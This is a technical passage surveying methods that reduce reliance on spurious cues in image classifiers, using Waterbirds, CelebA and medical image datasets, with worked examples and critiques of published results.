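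*Detecting Melanoma Fairly* used the estimated labels to discourage networks from encoding skin tone. One method improved performance by 14.8% on the clinical photographs from the Atlas, which appear to include more dark skin than ISIC does. The method may have reduced a skin tone bias, as the paper suggests, but clinical photographs also differ from dermoscopic images in lighting, scale and equipment, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of skin tone. Testing that would require measuring accuracy for each skin type on images taken in the same way, with enough cancers in every group. Such images would also help with training, because ignoring skin tone doesn't supply the missing examples of melanoma on dark skin.

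## Waterbirds: birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds combines real photographs of birds and landscapes, so it looks more natural than coloured digits. Sagawa and colleagues chose which bird appears in front of which landscape, which gives researchers more control over the cue than they have with skin images. Many later papers test their repairs on this dataset.

### Building the images

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph comes with the name of the species and an outline of the bird. Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds (such as gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the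 land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forests.

In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on a repair method, gives group sizes that fit the original paper's total of 4,795 images and its smallest group of 56:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Some papers attach these numbers to the wrong groups. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) and *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) both list 3,498 waterbirds on water. That can't be right, because fewer than a quarter of the birds in CUB are waterbirds.

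A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%. It would misclassify every image in the two minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

The validation set has 1,199 images and the test set has 5,794, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). In both sets, each class is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. With the training proportions, the test set would contain only about 68 waterbirds on land. The even split gives roughly 650, so accuracy on that group can be measured much more precisely.

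### How 60% becomes 97%

Sagawa and colleagues took a convolutional network pretrained on general images, ResNet-50, and fine-tuned it on Waterbirds. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

The 97.3% is a weighted average, not the share of test images that the network classified correctly. The test set has many more minority images than the training set, so the team measured accuracy in each group and weighted the results by the groups' shares of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up only 56 of the 4,795 training images, or about 1.2%, so the 40% error rate on them lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

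The paper does not give the other three group accuracies for this network. Suppose they are 99.5% for landbirds on land, 75% for landbirds on water and 96% for waterbirds on water. The weighted average is then

$$\frac{3498 \times 0.995 + 184 \times 0.75 + 56 \times 0.60 + 1057 \times 0.96}{4795} \approx 0.973,$$

which matches the reported figure. The same network would classify only about 85% of the actual test images correctly, because more than a third of them are landbirds on water.

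The weighted average is a fair estimate of accuracy on new images with the same group proportions as the training data, but it can hide an almost complete failure on the smallest group. When the team stopped standard training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8%, while accuracy on the worst group was only 6.7%.

### Group DRO step by step

In standard training, the 56 waterbirds on land have little influence on the average loss. Group DRO, which Bissoto and colleagues used on skin images, instead minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

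$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss on the training images in group $g$. Training on the single worst group at each step can be unstable, because a different group may be worst a moment later. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight $q_g$ and let the weights change gradually. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{q} \; \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta), \qquad q_g \ge 0, \quad \sum_g q_g = 1.$$

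This has the same solution, because no mixture of groups has a higher loss than the worst group. Each training step goes like this:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw an image from it.
2. Compute the loss $\ell$ on that image and multiply the group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small constant.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the image, in proportion to the group's new weight.

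Suppose all four weights start at 0.25 and $\eta = 0.1$. The losses are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.8 for landbirds on water, 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.3 for waterbirds on water. After one update for each group, the waterbirds on land have a weight of 0.28. If the losses stayed the same, that weight would reach 0.87 after twenty updates for each group. In real training, the group's loss falls as its weight grows, and weight shifts to another group once that group has the higher loss.

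A simpler method is to fix the weights in advance so that every group counts equally. Each waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. After the team searched over training settings for each method, the results were:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal group weights | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

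Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving the groups equal weight. Changing the weights during training adds 3.4 points. Equal weights can fall short because some groups are harder to learn than others. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for simple models with convex losses, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as group DRO, but finding those weights requires solving the group DRO problem first. Such weights may not exist for neural networks.

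### Why the network must not fit the training set perfectly

ResNet-50 can fit every image in the Waterbirds training set, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Once its loss is zero on every image, it is also zero for every group, so the network is optimal under the group DRO objective. This is true whether it learned what a waterbird looks like or used the background for most images and memorised the exceptions.

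Group DRO therefore needs strong *regularisation*, which means restricting the network so that it cannot fit all the training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried raising the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 1 and, separately, stopping after a single pass through the data.

| Regularisation | Standard: average | Standard: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
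| Default | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation alone reduces accuracy on the smallest group. When a network cannot fit every training image, standard training leaves this group poorly fitted, because errors on 56 images hardly raise the average loss. Group DRO avoids this by minimising the loss on the worst group.

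Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy with default regularisation. That was true for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the cue, but on Waterbirds their results show a rise from 60.0% to 76.9%. The group weights probably influenced which features the network learned before its training loss reached zero. The argument about zero loss shows that all perfect fits score equally on the objective, but the path of training can still lead to a better one.

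Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To compensate, the team added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land, so training concentrates on the small group until its loss is well below the others. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

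### Larger models can memorise the exceptions

If fitting every training image is the problem, a larger model might do worse on the minority because it can memorise more. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this, with equal group weights, in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*.

For Waterbirds, the study passed the images through a fixed ResNet-18, computed random combinations of its outputs, and trained logistic regression models on different numbers of these combinations, up to 10,000. A model with 90 combinations reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%. Models large enough to fit all the training images had higher average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was 57.6% at best. The study varied the size of the network itself only on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy fell from 74.4% for the narrowest network to below 40% for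 wide ones.

Their explanation rests on how much each rule has to memorise. A large model can fit awkward images through their private details, as in the worked regression, but each one takes extra weight, which training tends to keep small. A rule based on the background has to memorise the minority images. A rule based on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to recognise, and most of those are in the majority groups. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the squared lengths of the two weight vectors satisfy

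$$\|w_{\text{background}}\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \|w_{\text{bird}}\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training images, $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority images, $\sigma^2$ measures the strength of the private details, and the $\gamma$ values are constants. If the minority is small enough, the background rule needs less weight. Their theorem covers an extreme case, where at most one image in 2,001 is from the minority. A large enough model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong, while a small model with equal group weights can get less than a quarter wrong.

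The proof assumes that the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. Memorisation can also become the easier option without that assumption, because Nagarajan and colleagues' geometric skew can arise even when the core feature always predicts the correct label.

The harm from increasing model size also depends on regularisation. With a strong penalty on large weights, larger models did better on the worst group in Waterbirds, at least over the sizes tested. On CelebA, the best model was still a small one.

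### Why dropping images can beat reweighting them

Giving the groups equal weight may not be enough on Waterbirds, as a rough count shows. Suppose a model can always recognise the background, but the bird is unclear in 10% of the images. If the model relies on the background, it has to memorise the 240 minority images. If it relies on the bird, it has to memorise about 480 unclear ones. Reweighting does not change these counts. In Sagawa and colleagues' large linear models, it also leaves the maximum-margin solution unchanged, as does repeating the minority images.

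If we keep only 56 images from each group, 224 in total, the background is misleading in half of them. A model that relies on the background then has to memorise 112 images, compared with only about 22 for a model that relies on the bird.

This method, called *subsampling*, discards over 95% of the Waterbirds training images, yet larger models trained on the rest did better on both average and worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, a large network trained this way reached 84.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the best network trained on all the images with equal group weights.

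Subsampling has a smaller advantage over equal group weighting when researchers tune the training carefully. Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and chose the best settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Subsampling reached 89.1% and equal group weighting 87.6%, a difference within the variation between runs. This fits the explanation, because stopping early can prevent a network from memorising the exceptions. Subsampling was also faster, averaging 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 33 across four datasets.

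Which images remain also matters. *Mind the Tail* (2026) proposes choosing training images that cover a wide range of visual concepts. On Waterbirds, this method selected more images with mismatched backgrounds than the other selection methods did. To test whether this explained the benefit, the researchers drew random images with the same group proportions. Worst-group accuracy rose from 52.3% with ordinary random selection to 63.7%, but the proposed method still did better, so group proportions explained only part of its benefit.

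### Has the network already learned the birds?

Group DRO and subsampling change how the whole network learns. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that this is often unnecessary because standard training already produces good features of the bird, and the last layer merely gives too much weight to the background.

The last layer only weighs and adds up the features the earlier layers extract, so the bird could be well represented in those features and still have too little influence on the answer.

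To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds. They then tested each network on the usual composite images and on images of the same birds against plain grey:

| Training images | Worst group, composite images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
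| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row never saw a bird on the wrong background in training. It does terribly on misleading backgrounds, yet it recognises birds on grey almost as well as the network trained on balanced backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a composite image is close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This suggests that reducing the background's contribution could correct many of the errors.

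The network in the last row saw only grey backgrounds in training, so it could not have learned from Waterbirds that forests go with landbirds. Yet its worst-group accuracy on composite images is 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained with the 95% correlation. The unfamiliar backgrounds may cause its errors, or its earlier general training may have linked birds with their usual surroundings. Low worst-group accuracy alone therefore does not show that a network learned the background cue from the Waterbirds training set.

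### Deep feature reweighting

Kirichenko and colleagues based a repair called *deep feature reweighting* (DFR) on their claim. They take a network after standard training, discard its last layer and keep the others fixed. To replace the last layer, they train a logistic regression on the features that the remaining layers compute for a new set of images, with equal numbers from each group. In these balanced images, the background no longer predicts the label, so using it does little to improve the regression's predictions.

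For Waterbirds, the balanced images come from the validation set. The team keeps every image in the smallest group and randomly draws the same number from each of the others. They repeat this ten times and average the resulting weights. A penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and its strength is the only setting they have to tune.

DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% listed for group DRO. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Some loss is expected because the average weights each group by its share of the training data, where the background helps predict the label. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for a regression model, where relying on a spurious feature can improve performance on data like the training data.

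Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to find out what group DRO changes. Before DFR retrained the last layer, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for standard training and 90.6% for group DRO. Afterwards, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. If group DRO had produced much better features of the birds, its advantage should have survived the retraining. It disappeared, so most of it seems to come from how the last layer weighs the features. After DFR, specialised training improved on standard training by no more than one or two points on the other image and text datasets they tested.

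Other methods have since built on this idea. Li and colleagues, for example, assume that a network produces both core and spurious features and relies more on whichever are stronger.

### Objections to the claim about hidden layers

The networks were pretrained on general images before they were trained on Waterbirds, so some of what DFR recovers may come from pretraining instead of from standard training on the biased images. The study of model size supports this. Its ResNet-18 was never trained on Waterbirds, but a small model built on its outputs reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.4%. Izmailov and colleagues also found that the choice of pretraining and network design strongly affected the quality of the features. With ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, standard training followed by DFR reached 97%.

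Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues. The upper digit was the cue, and the harder lower half was the core feature. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could use the lower half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the agreement was perfect, this still worked well if the lower half was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car or truck. Simplicity bias can therefore keep the earlier layers from learning a feature well, and retraining the last layer cannot fix that.

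DFR also gets additional counterexamples because it trains on the validation images, which group DRO uses only to choose its settings. The training set contains 56 waterbirds on land, while the validation set has roughly 135. Kirichenko and colleagues acknowledge this difference but respond that almost every competing method already needs validation images with group labels, so developers might as well train on them. That is sensible advice for developers, but because the two methods train on different data, DFR's 1.5-point lead over group DRO does not show which makes better use of the same data.

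Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining the last layer on the original training images works less well. The network has already fitted those images, so its features may separate the minority groups there in ways that do not carry over to new images. DFR therefore works best with counterexamples the network has not seen.

It is also unclear how much the new layer still uses the background. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) raises this doubt in its title. The features still contain the background, and a regression trained on a few hundred images can give it some weight by accident. If worst-group accuracy is high, this can't cause many errors, but swapping the background behind the same bird tests for it more directly. These swaps are unusually clean on Waterbirds because its images are already composites. *Peel, Don't Whack*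 (2026) uses this test on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue.

### Comparing the published scores

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, compare their own method, which needs no group labels, with earlier ones. Their table gives worst-group accuracies of 92.9% for DFR and 89.9% for group DRO. Here are those figures beside earlier ones:

| Source | Standard training | Group DRO | DFR |
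|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% | |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Izmailov and colleagues | 68.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2% | 89.9% | 92.9% |

The 2026 figure for DFR is probably not a new measurement, because both it and the DFR figures for CelebA match the 2022 results down to the reported variation between runs. The table therefore shows that DFR is still a standard point of comparison but adds little evidence that the result can be reproduced.

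The averages in the two papers may not be comparable either. For standard training, Kirichenko and colleagues report an average accuracy of 98.1% and Luo and colleagues report 90.8%, although their worst-group accuracies are within two points. A gap of that size could arise if only one paper weighted its average by the training proportions.

The first column varies far more than the last two, from 63.7% to 85.5%. Idrissi and colleagues got the highest figure by trying 50 combinations of settings and choosing the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They used the groups only to choose the settings, not in the training itself. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy with standard training fell by an average of 15.6 points across four datasets. A new method can therefore look much better or worse depending on how thoroughly standard training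 was tuned.

Waterbirds makes such tuning easier than usual, because half of each class in the validation set is on the wrong background. If the validation set had the training proportions, it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error on 14 images is 8 points, which is too large to distinguish most of the methods in the table. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning on a skewed validation set could be harder and noisier. They balanced theirs to compare the methods under stable conditions.

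Even the test set has only roughly 650 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy near 92% on that group has a standard error of about one point. Some of that error cancels when two methods are tested on the same images, but a difference of a point or two is still weak evidence that one method is better.

### Mislabelled birds and artificial scenes

Some landbirds in Waterbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds. The original script searched species names for strings such as "tern", which also appears in "western" and "eastern". *Peel, Don't Whack* reports that this mislabeled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee. The Eastern Towhee should have the same problem, and a species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks it as a waterbird.

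CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so mislabeling three landbird species as waterbirds would add about 177 photographs to the 2,483 of real waterbirds. This would raise the share labeled as waterbirds from 21.1% to 22.6%, which fits the figure of about 23% that *Peel, Don't Whack* gives for the original script. Nearly 7% of the photographs labeled as waterbirds would then show landbirds.

If these species are equally common in the test set, a classifier that recognised every bird perfectly would score only about 93% on the "waterbirds on land" group. The best ResNet-50 scores are close to that, although this may be a coincidence. Networks can also learn the errors, because every image of a mislabelled species has the same wrong label. ConvNeXt's 97% suggests that this happens, since a network could hardly exceed 93% without classifying some of these landbirds as waterbirds. Above 93%,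 a higher score may mean that the network has learned more of the labelling errors.

The composite images are also unusual because a bird cut from one photograph and pasted onto another may have the wrong lighting or size for its surroundings. *SpurLens* (2025) raises the concern that vision-language models tested on Waterbirds could make errors because the images look artificial, rather than because of the background cue. The network trained on grey backgrounds gives some reason for the same concern about ordinary classifiers.

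A repair method's success on Waterbirds is a poor guide to its success on other datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies of repair methods across several datasets. Results on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with those on CelebA and negatively correlated with those on NICO++, another image dataset. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++. Scores varied about as much between methods on Waterbirds as on NICO++, so the disagreement does not come from all the methods scoring near the top on Waterbirds. A developer who picks a repair method for skin images by its rank on Waterbirds could easily pick the wrong one.

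## Repair methods compared when counterexamples are scarce

The Waterbirds training set contains 240 birds on the wrong background, and the validation set has about 600 more. A hospital with a small image collection may have fewer than a dozen such counterexamples. Delzer and Bender tested five repair methods under those conditions, including group DRO and DFR.

### Five tasks with a handful of counterexamples

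| Dataset | Task | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer metastases? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle primordial or growing? | Size of the follicle |

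For every task except Follicles, Delzer and Bender drew 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the *symmetric* version of each set, the cue agrees with the label in 98% of each class, so each of the two minority groups has 8 training images and 2 validation images. In the *asymmetric* version, the cue agrees with the label in half of one class and 98% of the other, which leaves one minority group of the same size. Follicles has 1,507 images and a naturally occurring correlation, and its smallest group has 117 images.

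They trained a ResNet-18 on each set, starting from random weights, and applied every repair to the same trained network. Their main measure is average group accuracy, the mean of the four group accuracies. A network that uses only the cue scores 50% on this measure in the symmetric sets. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network scored 97.5% on the validation images, but on the test images its average group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%.

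### Choosing between models with two images per group

Choosing settings by ordinary validation accuracy would favour the shortcut, because the cue alone gives 98% accuracy in the symmetric sets. Delzer and Bender therefore chose the settings for all but one method by average group accuracy on the validation set.

That removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One minority image moves the average by 12.5 points, as much as 49 majority images do.

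Suppose a poor model recognises 40% of minority images and a good one 80%. The chance of getting all four minority validation images right is

$$0.4^4 \approx 0.03 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8^4 \approx 0.41.$$

The good model will therefore usually miss at least one image. If a developer tries 100 settings that all produce poor models, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is over 90%, assuming independent errors. Models that start from the same network tend to make the same errors, so the real chance is lower, but it still grows with the number of settings.

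### Finding the cue as a direction inside the network

The explanation penalties used on the ISIC patches require an outline of the cue, but nobody can outline a colour cast or a person's gender. *Class artifact compensation* (ClArC) instead looks for the cue in the numbers that one layer of the network computes for an image, its activations $a$. Taking images from a single class, it compares those with the cue to those without it:

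$$v \;\propto\; \overline{a}_{\text{cue}} - \overline{a}_{\text{no cue}}.$$

Restricting this to one class keeps the difference between the classes out of $v$. Delzer and Bender write the formula as a covariance divided by a variance, which for a yes-or-no cue equals the difference in means with and without the cue. They also tried taking the direction from a linear classifier trained to detect the cue, but this usually worked less well.

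The projective version, P-ClArC, removes this direction from every image. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and $z$ the mean activation of images without the cue, it replaces $a$ with

$$a' = a - v\,v^\top (a - z).$$

Every image then has the same value along $v$, so the later layers cannot use that value to separate the classes. The method works best if the core feature lies at right angles to $v$. Suppose the first coordinate of $a$ holds the cue and the second holds the core feature, but the estimated direction is $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. The projection then turns a difference of $(0, 1)$ in the core feature into $(-0.48, 0.64)$, which shrinks the difference in the core coordinate by about a third and adds a difference in the cue coordinate. With only eight minority images to average, errors in the estimated direction are likely.

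RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and continues training with an added penalty,

$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

which is large when a small step along $v$ changes the network's output $f$. This is the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues applied to a direction in a hidden layer instead of a region of pixels. Delzer and Bender searched values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 10 million, along with the choice of layer and the form of the penalty, so this method gives chance the most opportunities.

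### Making counterexamples with a teacher

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) creates the missing images. It first trains an image generator on the biased training set. For each image, it then uses the generator to find a small, realistic edit that flips the network's answer, and a teacher, who would normally be a human expert, labels the edited image.

Suppose a picture shows a person who isn't smiling and has a faint watermark. If the generator makes the watermark bolder and the network now classifies the picture as "smiling", the teacher will still label it "not smiling". The method then adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label, as a new example in a minority group. If the generator changes the mouth instead, the teacher's label matches the network's new prediction, and the method discards the picture. Finally, the network trains on the enlarged set.

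CFKD doesn't require anyone to name the cue or label the groups. It can also work when a minority group is empty, whereas group DRO and DFR need images from every group. For example, ISIC has no images of malignant lesions with patches, and CFKD could in principle supply them if its generator can produce them.

CFKD requires a lot of work from the teacher, however. Delzer and Bender generated four edits per image, so a set of 1,000 images produced about 4,000 edits to judge. Their teacher was a network trained on a balanced version of the data, which no other method received. They also chose the final model by how often the teacher's labels confirmed that an edit had changed the class, so CFKD avoided the two-image problem that affected the other methods.

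### Results with the true group labels

These are the average group accuracies on the test images, in per cent:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
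| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD comes first on six of the nine sets. Its average gain over the uncorrected network is 19.4 points, compared with 14.3 for RR-ClArC, 10.6 for P-ClArC, 6.6 for group DRO and 4.2 for DFR.

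Worst-group accuracy separates the top two methods less clearly. CFKD leads on four of the nine datasets and RR-ClArC on three, and their overall averages are 63.4% and 60.5%. On the symmetric version of CelebA Blond, RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 55.8%, and CFKD raised it to 52.1%. The test set has only 165 blond men, so the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. Delzer and Bender write that only CFKD substantially improved generalisation on CelebA Blond, which is true of average group accuracy but not of worst-group accuracy on the symmetric version.

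CFKD failed most clearly on asymmetric Camelyon17, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%, while group DRO raised it to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited tissue images and found them plausible, but could not tell what had gone wrong. Judging such edits requires a pathologist, which is a serious drawback for a method meant for medical images.

DFR was limited by how little data it had to train on. In most sets, balancing the groups left 32 images, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already, so retraining had almost no errors to correct. DFR came second on the follicles set, where balancing left 93 images per group. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend retraining on images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method would start from the same data.

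They also suggest that changing only the last layer may not be enough for simple features such as brightness, but their own results count against this. By their description, CFKD, like DFR, retrained only the last layer, yet it reached 94.5% on symmetric Squares while DFR reached 52.1%. The earlier layers must therefore have represented the small square well enough, and DFR lacked suitable images.

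Group DRO was at a disadvantage too, because Delzer and Bender applied it to a network that had already finished standard training and had little error left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues used it from the start of training.

These choices make the comparison fairer in one sense, but they also affect the ranking. The researchers' ties to CFKD may affect it too. Bender was first author of the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD, and Delzer and Bender both worked on a 2025 follow-up, so their comparison isn't an independent test of the method.

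### Group labels from clustered saliency maps

Developers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy. This method clusters saliency maps to group images on which the network relies on similar evidence.

Clustering worked well on Squares. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, it put 30 images in the group of unsmiling people with a bold watermark, but only 6 of them belonged there. It gave no usable labels for asymmetric CelebA Smiling, symmetric Camelyon17 or either version of CelebA Blond. On the five remaining sets, average group accuracy changed as follows, with the result for true labels first and for SpRAy labels second:

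| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

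The wrong labels hurt RR-ClArC most, and on Follicles it ended up below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Sometimes the damage came from model selection instead of training. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, the search produced an RR-ClArC model that did nearly as well on the test images as the best one with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led Delzer and Bender to choose a worse one.

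The first row also indicates roughly how noisy the results are. SpRAy's labels for symmetric Squares are almost perfect, yet RR-ClArC scored 7.2 points higher with them than with the true labels. Differences of a few points elsewhere in these tables therefore mean little.

Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups. Delzer and Bender had to draw the clusters by hand on a plot, and they already knew which cue they were looking for. Sometimes the plot showed a different cue. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that appeared only in healthy tissue, and in CelebA Blond it grouped them by background colour. Those groupings were failures for this experiment, but they might have been useful to a developer looking for unknown cues.

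### Using mistakes in place of group labels

Much of the work on avoiding group labels uses the full CelebA hair-colour task. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, give these training counts:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 |

Only 2% of the men are blond, so being male is strong evidence against the label "blond". Being female is weak evidence for it, since three quarters of the women aren't blond either. The harm therefore falls mainly on blond men, who make up 0.9% of the images.

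*Just Train Twice* (JTT), a 2021 method, finds counterexamples through a network's mistakes. It first trains a network in the standard way, stops early, and lists the training images the network gets wrong. It then trains a new network, giving the listed images more weight.

The mistakes can stand in for minority membership because a network that follows the cue errs mostly where the cue misleads. Let $\rho$ be the share of images in which the cue agrees with the label, and $\varepsilon$ the share in which the network's answer departs from the cue. Garg and colleagues show that the minority's share of the mistakes is

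$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With $\rho = 0.95$, as in Waterbirds, and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, this gives a minority share of 72% among the images the second stage emphasises, compared with 5% of all images. If the first network follows the cue less closely, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the share falls to 17%, and the second stage mostly emphasises images that are difficult for other reasons. With $\rho = 0.98$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the share is exactly one half.

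JTT also requires that the first network has not memorised the exceptions. On seven of Delzer and Bender's nine sets, the network classified every training image correctly by the end of standard training, so the list of mistakes would have been empty. The first network's training must therefore stop at the right moment, which developers usually find using validation images with group labels.

Luo and colleagues list JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% with validation group labels and 40.6% without them, compared with 44.6% for standard training. On this task, JTT therefore beat standard training only when it had the labels it was supposed to make less necessary. Li and colleagues list the same 81.1% as a result that used no group labels, which conflicts with the other two papers and makes JTT look much less dependent on group labels than it is.

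Idrissi and colleagues found simple data balancing competitive on Waterbirds. One version balances only the classes, so it needs no group labels. On CelebA, this would raise blond men's share of the total weight from 0.9% to 2.9%. It would change nothing on Delzer and Bender's symmetric sets, because the classes are already equal in size. Balancing the groups in those sets by discarding images would leave 32 training images.

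### Newer ways to infer the groups

Li and colleagues look for images whose features lie closer to the average of another class than to that of their own. In their simple data model, with a cue of strength $B$, this identifies the minority when

$$B^2(2\rho - 1) > 1.$$

The worked regression gave the same condition for misclassifying the whole minority after one training step, because one step from zero points the weights along the difference between the class averages. In that regression, the distance test therefore finds the same images as JTT would if stopped after the first step, but it doesn't require choosing when to stop. Both fail when the cue is too weak to dominate. After the distance test, the full method removes the inferred spurious features and retrains the classifier, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 84.3% on CelebA.

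Luo and colleagues cluster the images within each class and train an image generator on the clusters. They use it to generate extra training images for the rare clusters and a balanced set for retraining the last layer. The method reached 85.7% on CelebA. Like CFKD, it generates images that the dataset lacks, but it has no teacher to check them. The labels come from the text prompts, and a rare cluster may reflect an unusual pose or lighting instead of a cue.

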